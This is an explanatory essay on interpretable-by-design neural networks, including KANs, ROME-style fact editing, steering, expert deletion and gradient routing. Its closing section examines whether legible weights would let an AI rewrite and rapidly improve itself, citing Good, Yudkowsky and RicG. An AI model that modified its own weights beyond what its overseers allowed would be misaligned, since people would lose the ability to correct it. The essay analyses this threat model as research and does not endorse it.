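The KAN layer has about 11 times as many parameters as an ordinary layer of the same width, but does about 131 times as much arithmetic because the code computes the basis functions separately for every edge. An ordinary square layer with the same number of parameters would be about 212 neurons wide, and one with the same arithmetic about 730. A KAN therefore saves compute only if it can match the performance of an ordinary network many times its width.

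Grid refinement, which ordinary networks lack, lets a researcher train a small KAN with coarse curves and then make the curves finer without starting again. The program uses least squares to fit a new spline with more intervals to the old one, so the curve keeps its shape, and training continues with more coefficients to adjust. In theory, doubling the number of intervals in a cubic spline cuts the error by a factor of 16. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the factor was closer to eight because a few examples, probably near the edges of the range, had much larger errors.

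Too much refinement can also increase error on new data. On a problem with 1,000 training examples, a KAN with 15 edges had its lowest error on new data at about 50 intervals, and the error rose after that. At 67 intervals, the network had about as many coefficients as training examples.

### From a network to a formula

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the route to a formula with

f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²)

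An imaginary user, Alice, has a table of values for x, y and f but doesn't know the formula. She starts with a KAN that has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, written [2, 5, 1].

She trains it with a penalty that discourages unnecessary curves:

prediction loss + λ × (total size of the curves + entropy)

A curve's size is the average magnitude of its output, and the entropy is high when the total size is spread over many curves. Two curves of size 0.5 have the same total size as one curve of size 1 and one of size 0, but the first pair has an entropy of 0.69 and the second has an entropy of 0. The entropy penalty therefore favours networks that rely on a few curves.

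The program then keeps a hidden node only if its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both have a size above 0.01. Four of the five nodes fail this test, which leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three curves: one for x, one for y, and one for the sum of the first two curves' outputs.

Next, Alice looks at the plots and guesses a sine, a square and an exponential. If she doesn't recognise a curve, the software can suggest candidates. For each guess f, it finds the constants that best fit

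c × f(ax + b) + d

to the curve. Further training of these constants drives the loss down to the limit of the computer's precision, and the network becomes exp(1.0 y² + 1.0 sin(3.14 x)). With x = 0.5 and y = 1, the inner curves each give 1, and the outer one turns their sum into e² ≈ 7.39.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that existing symbolic regression programs, which search directly for a formula, could also solve this problem. They argue that KANs are more useful when the search fails, because the user can still look at the curves. A KAN can also show the shape of a function that has no simple formula, such as a Bessel function, a wavy curve common in physics.

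### Where the formulas stop being readable

Even a tiny KAN can express the same function in several ways. In the example, adding 3 to the curve for x and subtracting 3 inside the exponential changes two of the plots but not the prediction. For multiplication, Liu and colleagues had planned to use (x + y)² − (x − y)², but the trained network used (x + y)² − x² − y², and a person can see why both are correct.

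With real data, the alternatives are harder to choose between. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to predict a knot's signature, an even number that helps mathematicians tell knots apart. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already found a simple formula for a closely related quantity, using three other measurements of the knot: λ, μᵣ and μᵢ. Here are some of the formulas and how often each predicts the right signature:

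| Source | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind researchers | λμᵣ ÷ (μᵣ² + μᵢ²) | 83.1% |
| KAN, found automatically | Nested exponentials, sines, tangents and powers | 84.0% |
| KAN, fitted to a ratio of polynomials | 4.76λμᵣ ÷ (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²) | 82.8% |
| Two KANs, one divided by the other | A ratio that leaves out μᵢ | 77.8% |

The automatic formula is the most accurate and by far the hardest to read. On this data it behaves almost exactly like DeepMind's formula (r² = 0.997), but this isn't apparent from reading it. The simpler version appeared only after a person assumed the answer was a ratio of polynomials. The KANs and DeepMind's analysis also differed on which part of μ matters more.

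In a physics example, the known boundary between two states of a material is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. A KAN produced a formula that was 99.0% accurate but included extra terms in E, E², α and α². When the formula is scaled so that the coefficient of αE is 1, its constant is about −2.6 instead of −2. Someone who didn't know the correct formula could easily think the extra terms described real physical effects.

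Deeper networks are also harder to read because the axes of their curves have no obvious meaning. In the [2, 1, 1] network, the last curve's horizontal axis is sin(πx) + y², which a person can name after reading the two curves below it. With many inputs and layers, every plot is still exact, but each axis is a sum of many curves of other sums. Small networks can be puzzling too. Liu and colleagues expected to need five layers for Einstein's rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv). The KANs needed only two, because they converted each velocity to its "rapidity", added the rapidities and converted back. Physicists know this trick, but Liu and colleagues warn that such compression can make a network subtle to interpret.

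KANs were also used to search for relations among 18 knot measurements, without specifying which measurement to predict. The 200 trained networks fell into three groups, each corresponding to a relation mathematicians already knew.

### The accuracy claims

Liu and colleagues reported that KANs were much more accurate than ordinary networks (MLPs) on small scientific problems. On 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, KANs had lower errors than MLPs with the same number of parameters. When solving a differential equation, a KAN with about 100 parameters had a mean squared error one-hundredth that of an MLP with about 10,000.

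The gains were less consistent on other tests. On a set of formulas from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two kinds of network performed about equally well. The KANs typically took ten times as long to train. Liu and colleagues note that testing on a known formula may favour KANs, which are good at representing formulas.

On the knot problem, a KAN with about 200 parameters predicted the signature correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's MLP, which had about 300,000. A later version of the paper reports that a laboratory at Georgia Tech achieved 80% using an MLP with only 60 parameters. DeepMind's MLP was a misleading baseline because it was far larger than the problem required, so most of the apparent reduction in parameters had little to do with the KAN's learned curves.

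### Comparisons on equal terms

Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs with either the same number of parameters or the same amount of arithmetic:

| Task | Equal parameters | Equal arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas (8) | KAN better on 7 | KAN better on 2, worse on 1, otherwise about equal |
| General machine-learning datasets (8) | MLP better on 6, one tie, KAN better on 1 | MLP generally better |
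| Images (8) | MLP better on all | MLP better on all |
| Audio (2) | MLP better on both | MLP better on both |
| Text classification (2) | MLP better on 1, KAN slightly better on 1 | MLP better on 1, seemingly better on the other |

Another experiment tested where the KANs' advantage on formulas comes from. A KAN layer can be seen as an ordinary layer whose activation functions are learned splines, so the experiment gave MLPs spline activations too. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on every formula. It made little difference whether the network had a separate curve for every edge or only one for each input or output. This weakens the accuracy argument for the KAN design, because the separate curves are the reason the network needs so much computation. However, they also let readers see each input's effect on each output directly.

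Liu and colleagues also claimed that KANs resist forgetting. Because each hump is local, new data should leave distant parts of a curve unchanged, and a KAN did keep what it had learned about five separate peaks in a line. Yu and colleagues ran a harder test, training networks on images of the handwritten digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. In the largest test at equal parameter counts, the KAN got 95% right on the last group but 0% on each of the earlier two, while the MLP got 74%, 65% and 88% on the three groups in order.

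The KANs in these tests had at most 16 nodes in each hidden layer (32 in a follow-up), so the results are weak evidence of how large ones perform. Other researchers have found problems with scaling KANs up. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical assessment by Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024, revised September 2025), reports substantial discrepancies between the claims made for KANs and the evidence. Gao and colleagues, in their survey of legible designs, summarise its findings as heavy computation, unstable training, and worse performance than MLPs as models or their inputs grow. *Understanding the Limitations of B-Spline KANs*, a workshop paper, also found that KANs needed more computation and performed worse on real-world tasks.

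Later comparisons are more mixed than these verdicts suggest:

- In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate on 9 of 12 classification datasets with structured data. This contradicts the pattern that Yu and colleagues found.
- *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found that the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate. The best KAN was much smaller and trained significantly faster.
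- *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), a physics study, found that a KAN clearly beat an MLP with default settings. Against an MLP with a better activation function and a tuned learning rate, the difference was at least nine times smaller. Which one came out ahead depended on whether the comparison counted passes through the data or seconds.

The physics study also helps explain why published results disagree. A gap between KANs and MLPs can come from a poorly tuned MLP or slow KAN code as easily as from the difference in design. In the study, KANs needed fewer parameters than MLPs for the same accuracy in networks with roughly 400 to 10,000 parameters, but they were no more likely to succeed within a fixed running time.

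KAN 2.0, a follow-up by Liu and colleagues, is designed for science rather than for these benchmarks. It adds nodes that multiply, so a network no longer has to build a product from squares. It also adds a compiler that turns a known formula into a starting network. *SW-KAN* (2026) credits these tools with automating the discovery of conservation laws in physics. According to *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), the standard way to get a formula is still to fit known functions to the curves after training.

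For scientific fitting, KANs are about as accurate as ordinary neural networks and often need fewer parameters. Training took about ten times as long with the original code, but no longer than for ordinary networks in some later comparisons. Extra training time can be worthwhile when the researcher wants the formula itself, especially if the problem has only a few inputs and a smooth answer.

### KAN layers in transformers

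The layers of neurons in a transformer are an obvious place for learned curves, but a separate spline for every edge would be slow. The Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer, an image model, instead lets a group of channels share one curve, defined as the ratio of two polynomials. In theory, it does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary transformer, but in *FlashKAT*, Raffel and Chen (2025) found that it trained 123 times slower. They traced the delay to the chip waiting for memory, mostly while the software added up corrections to the curves. Their new code trained the model up to 86.5 times faster than the old code. If both figures held for the same model, training would still take about 1.4 times as long as for an ordinary transformer.

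Alves and Vicente (2026) tested several such designs on text in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*. Their most readable model has six layers, about 10 million parameters and a true spline on every edge. They trained it on 60,000 short exchanges with a fictional fish. Its feed-forward layers contain 884,736 curves, and they reconstructed every one.

They took the 50 most active curves in each layer and tried to match them to six simple functions, such as a cubic polynomial or a sigmoid. With two grid intervals, almost all of the curves matched closely. Finer grids changed that:

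| Grid intervals | Loss | Active curves that match a simple function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1% |

Much of the apparent simplicity at two intervals comes from having only six basic shapes to combine. Even in an untrained network with random weights, about 63% of the curves matched. Training did make the active curves simpler, but the network could hardly produce a complicated curve to begin with. Alves and Vicente call the losses at 2, 5 and 10 intervals comparable, but the loss at 10 is 29% higher than at 2. The 20-interval model never trained properly.

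A close match to a cubic also reveals little about what the curve is for. Each curve connects one unnamed channel of the residual stream to another, so a person can read its shape without knowing what it measures. There are also 884,736 curves, too many to inspect one at a time. The curves were useful for finding computation that the model could lose. Removing the least active 20 to 25% raised the loss by less than 0.005, but removing the least active neurons from an ordinary model worked almost as well.

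On another collection of about 10 million words, Alves and Vicente trained the leading designs from ten random starts each. Two models with shared curves had slightly lower losses (3.781 and 3.800) than one with ordinary GELU neurons (3.820), but the loss was lower still (3.770) with SwiGLU, the kind of neuron most common in current large models. All four scored similarly at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, between 62.4% and 63.1%, while the model with a spline on every edge scored about 59%.

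Speed was the more obvious problem. One shared-curve layer did only 0.7% more arithmetic than an ordinary one but took 9.2 times as long on an Apple laptop chip and 5.5 times as long on an Nvidia GPU. Software is much better optimised for ordinary layers, just as it is better optimised for dense matrices than for sparse ones. Automatic compilation removed only part of the slowdown.

Alves and Vicente also tried two designs at larger sizes. The last column below estimates the compute multiplier in running time by combining the extra time with the time needed to make up the extra loss, using the power law from earlier with α = 0.3 and no loss floor:

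| Design | Parameters | Extra loss | Extra time per token | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spline on every edge | 10 million | 4.1% | 1.9 times | 2.2 |
| A tiny network on every edge | 125 million | 8.4% | 1.1 times | 1.5 |
| Shared rational curves | 286 million | 5.2% | 1.8 times | 2.1 |

The estimates are rough because the two larger designs had only one run each and the first row compares the KAN with a slightly larger ordinary model. The loss floor could also matter a lot, particularly for the fish conversations, where every model was already close to the lowest loss it could reach. The 286-million-parameter model improved when trained for twice as long, but its loss was still higher than the ordinary model had reached in half the time.

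In language models, the measured penalty for using KANs is roughly a factor of two in running time, far below the 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse transformers. But the gain in legibility is also much smaller. Alves and Vicente examined individual curves only in their small models, and most of the active curves matched simple functions only when the grid had two intervals. The KANs that came closest to ordinary models in loss used shared curves between dense weight matrices, so their connections are as tangled as those in an ordinary model. Nobody has yet shown that a KAN language model with more than a few tens of millions of parameters can be read, even one curve at a time.

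## Changing a model by editing its readable parts

Deliberately changing one thing about a network is a good test of whether someone understands it. This takes four steps: finding the part responsible for a behaviour, predicting what changing it would do, making the change, and checking that nothing else changed. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey around locating a component and then steering it, which covers the first and third steps. Making the change is easy in any network, because the weights are stored numbers that can be overwritten. Legibility should help most with predicting the effect and knowing what to check.

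To make the toy model from the first section close round brackets with "]", someone could change the round neuron's writing weight from 1 to −1. They could instead change the number that "(" starts with in the kind channel, also from 1 to −1. The last column below uses the altered toy model, in which numerals also activate the round neuron.

| Edit | After "( x" | After "[ x" | After a numeral, in the altered model |
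|---|---|---|---|
| None | ")" at 97% | "]" at 97% | Pushes towards ")" |
| Round neuron writes −1 | "]" at 97% | "]" at 97% | Pushes towards "]" |
| "(" starts with −1 in the kind channel | "]" at 97% | "]" at 97% | Pushes towards ")" |

Both edits do what the editor wanted, but reversing the neuron also changes how the model treats numerals. Reading all of the neuron's connections lets an editor predict this change. An editor who has only observed how the neuron responds to brackets won't expect it and may not think to test numerals afterwards.

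### Rewriting a fact in a dense model

People already edit ordinary dense models, so models designed to be legible have to allow better edits. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes one fact at a time, such as making the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

To find where a model recalls a fact, researchers add random noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then run the noisy text again, restoring one internal activation at a time to its original value, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, the activations that raised it most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and came mainly from the MLPs.

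ROME then edits the writing weights W of one middle MLP. It treats W as a lookup table, in which the neurons' activations k at the subject's last token are the key and the layer's output v is the value. An optimiser finds the output v\* that would make the model answer "Paris", and the edit is

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

C records which neurons ordinary text activates strongly and which it activates together. It steers the change toward directions that other text rarely uses. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and one output. The subject activates the neurons at 0.6 and 0.8, and the output has to fall by 2. Ordinary text activates the neurons independently, with an average squared activation of 1 for neuron 1 and 0.1 for neuron 2.

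| | Change to neuron 1's weight | Change to neuron 2's weight | Effect on the edited subject | Effect on text that activates only neuron 1, at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit that ignores C | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| ROME | −0.18 | −2.37 | −2 | −0.18 |

The side effect on common text shrinks by a factor of nearly seven, but the output on text that activates neuron 2 changes more than it would have otherwise.

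Meng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. For each one, they checked whether the model now rated the false answer as more likely than the true one, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it still gave the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Prefers the new fact | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
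|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Changing neurons linked to the fact | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME is the only method that does well in all three columns. Editing individual neurons hardly changed the model's facts, though it sounds like the more interpretable approach.

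ROME changes a fact in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as it was, so a full correction takes two edits. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than the limited-training method's, but also somewhat less fluent, a loss of fluency that the automatic scores had not shown. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge rather than a practical way to update them. Their follow-up method, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once.

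### Knowing where a fact is does not say where to edit

ROME's success suggested that locating where a model stores a fact helps in editing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had learned. For each fact, they added noise to the input to lower the probability of the correct answer, then restored one layer's original activations at a time and measured what fraction of the lost probability returned. If noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 and restoring a layer brings it back to 0.5, the layer scores 0.54. They then edited the fact at different layers and measured how well each edit worked.

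Tracing results were almost unrelated to edit success. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits inside that range still worked.

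The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds because much of the variation probably comes from the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. The near-zero correlation is the more important result, and it also held for MEMIT and ordinary training. Hase and colleagues did find a relationship when they redesigned the editing problem to resemble the tracing experiment, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results.

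The toy model suggests why. Changing the starting number of "(" redirects the answer before it reaches the neuron that normally produces it. A transformer's layers all add to the same stream, so an edit in one place can override what another place contributes. Even a good explanation of how the model produces an answer therefore doesn't settle where to intervene, because that depends on what else passes through each place.

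### What happens after thousands of edits

A dense edit is also hard to keep local. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer writing to 1,600 channels, so one ROME edit changes about 10 million weights, most of them very slightly. These small changes can add up. *KLOD* (2026) reviews evidence that models forget earlier edits as new ones accumulate, and that editing can harm reasoning and question answering.

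In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), LLaMA models scored 0.0 on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and on GSM8K after a sequence of MEMIT edits to medical facts. A newer method, AlphaEdit, preserved most general abilities after 100 edits in a row. But *HiEdit* (2026) compares methods including AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B after 2,000 to 20,000 edits, and the older methods often produced broken text or lost edits, especially early ones. That paper promotes a rival method, which chooses different layers for different facts.

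*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to damage to a matrix's dominant singular directions, along which the matrix has its largest effects. Filtering out the part of each update that interferes with those directions preserved general abilities much better.

Collapse can be avoided, at least as measured by the usual benchmarks. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies runs of 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and finds that, with a suitable normalisation step, early edits make later ones work better. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) adds facts in five batches through further training, with modest forgetting and no loss on MMLU. Neither method makes the model easier to read. Both constrain the update statistically and then test the result, so a side effect that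 no benchmark covers would go unnoticed.

### Steering a dense model through its sparse partner

The edits so far change weights, so they apply to every later input and to every copy of the edited model. Many demonstrations on legible models change activations instead, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Such a change lasts only while someone keeps applying it, so it is easy to undo. If it adds the same list of numbers to the stream at every token, a developer can make it permanent by adding that list to a layer's bias, which has the same effect.

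Gao and colleagues made temporary changes to a four-layer dense model through its bridges, which translate between the dense model and a sparse partner. They pruned the sparse model for a task, picked a channel by hand that seemed important and readable, and worked out what change to make there. For each token, the change to the dense model was

strength × (activation wanted − activation now) × the channel's row in the bridge

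The row lists how much each dense channel should change when the sparse channel changes by one, after a correction for the different sizes of the two models' activations. The strength runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full change). If the sparse channel is 1.5 inside a double-quoted string and −1.5 inside a single-quoted one, switching from double to single at full strength adds −3 times the row to the dense channels.

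In one test, the text contained a double-quoted string, and the researchers moved the quote-type channel towards its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the other, the code ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, and they moved a channel towards its value after "while True", which should be followed by a colon. This channel is strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than that of the single quote had. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents.

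The prediction made from the sparse model held in the dense one. But both tests involve a choice between two tokens and use a channel picked by hand. They measure only the intended token, so they give no evidence about what the same change would do to other text. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary.

Some of the checks on the sparse model come closer to being lasting edits whose side effects were measured. For instance, holding the query constant in the string-closing circuit barely raised the loss across the training data. This tests the last step on far more than one task, though the aim was to simplify the model without changing its behaviour.

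### Turning up a concept

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that has built-in concepts and learns by filling in masked tokens. Just before the output, the model rebuilds its stream as a sum of labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Each concept has a direction, a list of numbers that the model learns along with its other weights. With an ordinary model, researchers have to estimate such directions after training.

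To steer towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its direction to the stream at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. The same strength affects some concepts more than others, so they set it separately for each:

strength = target ÷ largest rise in any token's score per unit of the direction

If the target increase is 10, a direction that raises its top token's score by 0.5 per unit of strength needs a strength of 20, and one that raises it by 0.25 needs 40.

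Subtracting a concept to suppress it can have side effects. Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the direction had been lowering their scores. The solution was to subtract only from the tokens that the concept promotes. Because the model's parts are readable, a person can see the side effect in the concept's list of token scores before generating any text.

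Results on the first finished version were disappointing. Madsen and colleagues chose 72 concepts at random, generated 128 tokens for each, and had a language model give the text two grades from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it showed the concept and one for its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average grades, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
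|---|---|---|---|
| First version, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First version, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| First version, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Asking the model for a concept worked better overall than steering towards it. About a third of the concepts never activated at any steering strength. The model had used these directions throughout training, but nobody had changed them from outside, so it had not been trained to respond sensibly to such changes.

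Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to injected concepts. In four short phases, they injected concepts and rewarded the model for activating the concept and for choosing words that express it. In a smaller trial, extra training without these phases raised the combined score from 1.020 to 1.088, and extra training with them raised it to 1.189, so the phases account for about 60% of the gain. Benchmark scores barely changed, with MMLU going from 37.0% to 38.4% and GSM8K from 43.1% to 41.5%.

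Steering the final model scored 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 that prompting achieved on the first version. The further training may have improved prompting too, so steering might be further behind than these scores show. The table also has no dense model for comparison, and Shone and Dunlap found that ordinary neurons can steer a dense model about as well as trained methods do.

More important for editing, labelling a direction didn't make its effect fully predictable. Its effect on the final scores was known, but its effect on the layers in between had to be trained in. Permanently deleting a concept by setting its direction to zero in the weights might also fail, because the unlabelled concepts and the remainder could still carry the same information.

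### Deleting a module

A blunter edit is to delete a module, which permanently removes what it does. The editor needs to be confident about what the module contains but doesn't need to understand how it works.

When someone deletes an expert from a mixture-of-experts model, the router may replace it with one that had ranked too low to run. In the four-expert example from earlier, the shares were 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the router ran the top two. With expert 1 deleted, the router runs experts 2 and 3, with shares of 0.67 and 0.24. How well this works depends on how much the experts overlap.

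The effect of removing experts depends heavily on how the model was trained. Keeping only a quarter of the experts for each subject hurt EMO far less than it hurt an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, switching off one layer's "standing committee", the group of experts it relies on across subjects, pushed exam scores below the level of random guessing.

However, EMO measures how well the model does on the subject whose experts are kept. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge needs to measure how badly it does on the subject whose experts are deleted. Good performance on medicine after the law experts are deleted doesn't show that the model has lost its knowledge of law, since the remaining experts may contain some.

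Gradient routing is designed to make capabilities removable. If a developer of the toy model lets numerals update only the digit neuron, that neuron's two weights hold everything the neurons learned from numerals. Setting both weights to zero removes that learning and leaves the bracket circuit's computation unchanged. In a language model the separation is less complete, because unlabelled text on the same subject can train other parts of the network. The checking step should therefore include trying to restore the capability with a little extra training. If a few examples are enough to restore it, the deletion mostly hid the knowledge rather than removed it.

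### Changing a curve

A small Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) allows the most complete prediction of an edit's effect among the designs covered here. The example KAN discussed earlier computes exp(sin(πx) + y²), with one curve for x, one for y and one for the sum of those two curves' outputs. If a scientist replaces the y curve with the straight line y and leaves the other curves unchanged, the network will compute exp(sin(πx) + y).

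The edit multiplies the output by exp(y − y²), whatever x is. The scientist therefore knows before running the model that the output will stay the same at y = 0 and y = 1 and rise by 28% at y = 0.5. At x = 0.5, that is a rise from 3.49 to 4.48. They can also make a smaller edit by changing the height of one hump in the spline, which affects only a short range of y. These changes are permanent, and the prediction covers every possible input, while a benchmark tests only some of them.

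The scientist can predict what an edit does by following the edited curve's effect to the output, which here means through one more curve. In the small language model that Alves and Vicente examined, a curve connects two unnamed channels, and its effect passes through later layers along with those of hundreds of thousands of other curves. Editing a curve is just as easy there, but the scientist would have to run the model to learn what the edit does.

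### Writing the weights from a specification

An editor who knows exactly what a network should do can write the weights directly instead of training it. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) automates this by compiling programs into transformers. The toy model's weights were also written without training, from a description of bracket matching.

Addition shows how small such a network can be. To add one column of digits, let s be the two digits plus the carry from the column to the right. Three neurons are enough:

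| Neuron | Computes | Writes to the carry channel | Writes to the digit channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(s − 9) | +1 | −10 |
| B | ReLU(s − 10) | −1 | +10 |
| C | ReLU(s) | 0 | +1 |

For 7 + 5 with a carry of 1, the sum s is 13 and the neurons output 4, 3 and 13. The carry is 4 − 3 = 1, and the digit is −40 + 30 + 13 = 3. Each neuron reads three channels with a weight of 1, which makes nine reading weights. With two biases and five writing weights, there are 16 nonzero numbers in total. The same 16 work for every column, so the network can add numbers of any length it can process. A full transformer would need more weights to fetch the digits and pass the carry along.

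This network is also easy to edit. To make it add in base 8, someone changes four numbers, replacing 9 and 10 with 7 and 8 in the biases and 10 with 8 in the writing weights. The editor can then check the result on all 128 possible columns. A dense network that had learned addition from examples would probably need retraining to make the same change.

### How much is the architecture and how much the task

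The adder example works mainly because addition has a short, exact rule that people already know. Writing that rule as sparse weights makes it easy to edit, but no architecture would supply a rule that short for judging whether an essay is persuasive. The KAN example also worked because the answer was a simple formula to begin with. The bridge edits are an intermediate case, since their targets were as simple as tasks in code can be, but the researchers had to find the relevant channel in a network that had learned it from data.

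Two comparisons hold the task fixed, so they are better evidence about design. In the first, EMO and the ordinary mixture had the same architecture and differed in how the router chose experts during training, so EMO's smaller loss is an effect of design. In the second, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim deleted one weight at a time and tested whether a rule correctly predicted where the model would get worse. The rules were right far more often in the sparse models than in the dense ones, so sparsity seems to make the effect of a small change easier to predict, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable prediction.

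ROME made thousands of successful edits, one at a time, to dense models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, which are much larger than any of the weight-sparse models. People would want to make edits like these, but edits to the designed networks have more predictable effects.

A fair test would edit a sparse and a dense model with the same loss to make the same change, such as closing every double-quoted string with a single quote, then compare how well each edit worked and how much it harmed performance on other code. This would also reveal a mistake that a comparison of circuit sizes would miss. Drori showed that a node can represent one thing in a pruned circuit and another in the whole model. Someone who edited the model based on such a circuit would misunderstand what the node does, and would discover this only when testing the edit.

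## Whether legibility would help an AI rewrite itself

So far, people have chosen the edits to legible networks and checked the results. Long before deep learning, some writers expected that a machine would eventually make such changes to itself, and get better at making them each time. If current AI systems can't do this because their weights are unreadable, legible networks might make self-improvement easier as well as make AI systems easier to check.

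### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic argument for machines improving on themselves in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good also thought people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could build the first such machine.

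Unlike Good's machine, which designs a successor, Eliezer Yudkowsky's seed AI works on itself. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a Published*, a notice posted by the Foresight Institute, he described it as an AI that can "understand and rewrite its own source code". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected it to enhance itself until it could decide what to do next. He returned to the idea in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001).

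This picture assumes that the important parts of an AI are in its source code. A language model's code is short, and its abilities are in billions of weights that nobody wrote. Rewriting the code changes how the model trains or runs, but the code doesn't show how the model does something it has learned, such as closing a bracket. In a 2002 email exchange with Yudkowsky, *Re: Seed AI milestones*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished a kind of self-modification, like the human brain's, that leaves the low-level learning algorithms fixed. A neural network that keeps training also changes in this way, without reading or redesigning itself.

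RicG's *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an AI might get past this. The AI studies its own weights until it can write down the algorithms they carry out. It replaces some or all of the network with those algorithms, then improves them directly, without expensive training. RicG's AI has to make itself readable first. A network that was legible by design would have that work done already, so the argument that legibility leads to rapid self-improvement needs four premises:

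1. Unreadable weights are the main thing stopping AI systems from improving themselves.
2. Legible designs make networks readable at the size of the most capable models.
3. The AI can afford the extra compute, or find a way around it.
4. Deliberate edits improve a network more than further training does.

### Are unreadable weights the bottleneck?

People built today's language models without meeting Good's condition. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) point out in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that most advances in capability came from a mix of high-level insights and trial and error, and very few from analyzing the internals of particular networks. An AI could presumably make progress the same way.

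Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) suggests that AI progress has other bottlenecks. It describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. In its view, AI systems still lag behind people mainly in judgement, such as choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. Computing power, energy and chip production could also limit progress. Readable weights would not increase chip production, and it isn't obvious that they would improve judgement.

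The best argument that legibility would help an AI rewrite itself is that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow. A commenter on Nate Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) at first doubted that interpretability would lead to better models, but heard the argument that costly experiments would push researchers to look to interpretability for ideas. An AI that could see why a training run had gone wrong would also waste fewer runs.

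*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole AI development system with three quantities: how much a better AI speeds up research, how much harder progress becomes as capability rises, and how long an improvement takes to speed up research. Editing weights directly would mainly shorten that delay, because an edit takes less time than a training run. This would be valuable, but self-improvement already works to some extent by other routes, which unreadable weights don't block.

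### Could an AI read a network as large as itself?

Gao and colleagues could not keep their sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far below the size of a frontier model. Lucius, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, proposed a demanding test of real understanding: people would write a language model by hand in C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. Understanding a circuit that closes quotation marks falls far short of passing that test.

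An AI might succeed at work that people don't have time to finish. The closest existing tool is Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's automated labelling pipeline, in which a language model writes the rule for each weight as a short Python function, so no person has to inspect the weights.

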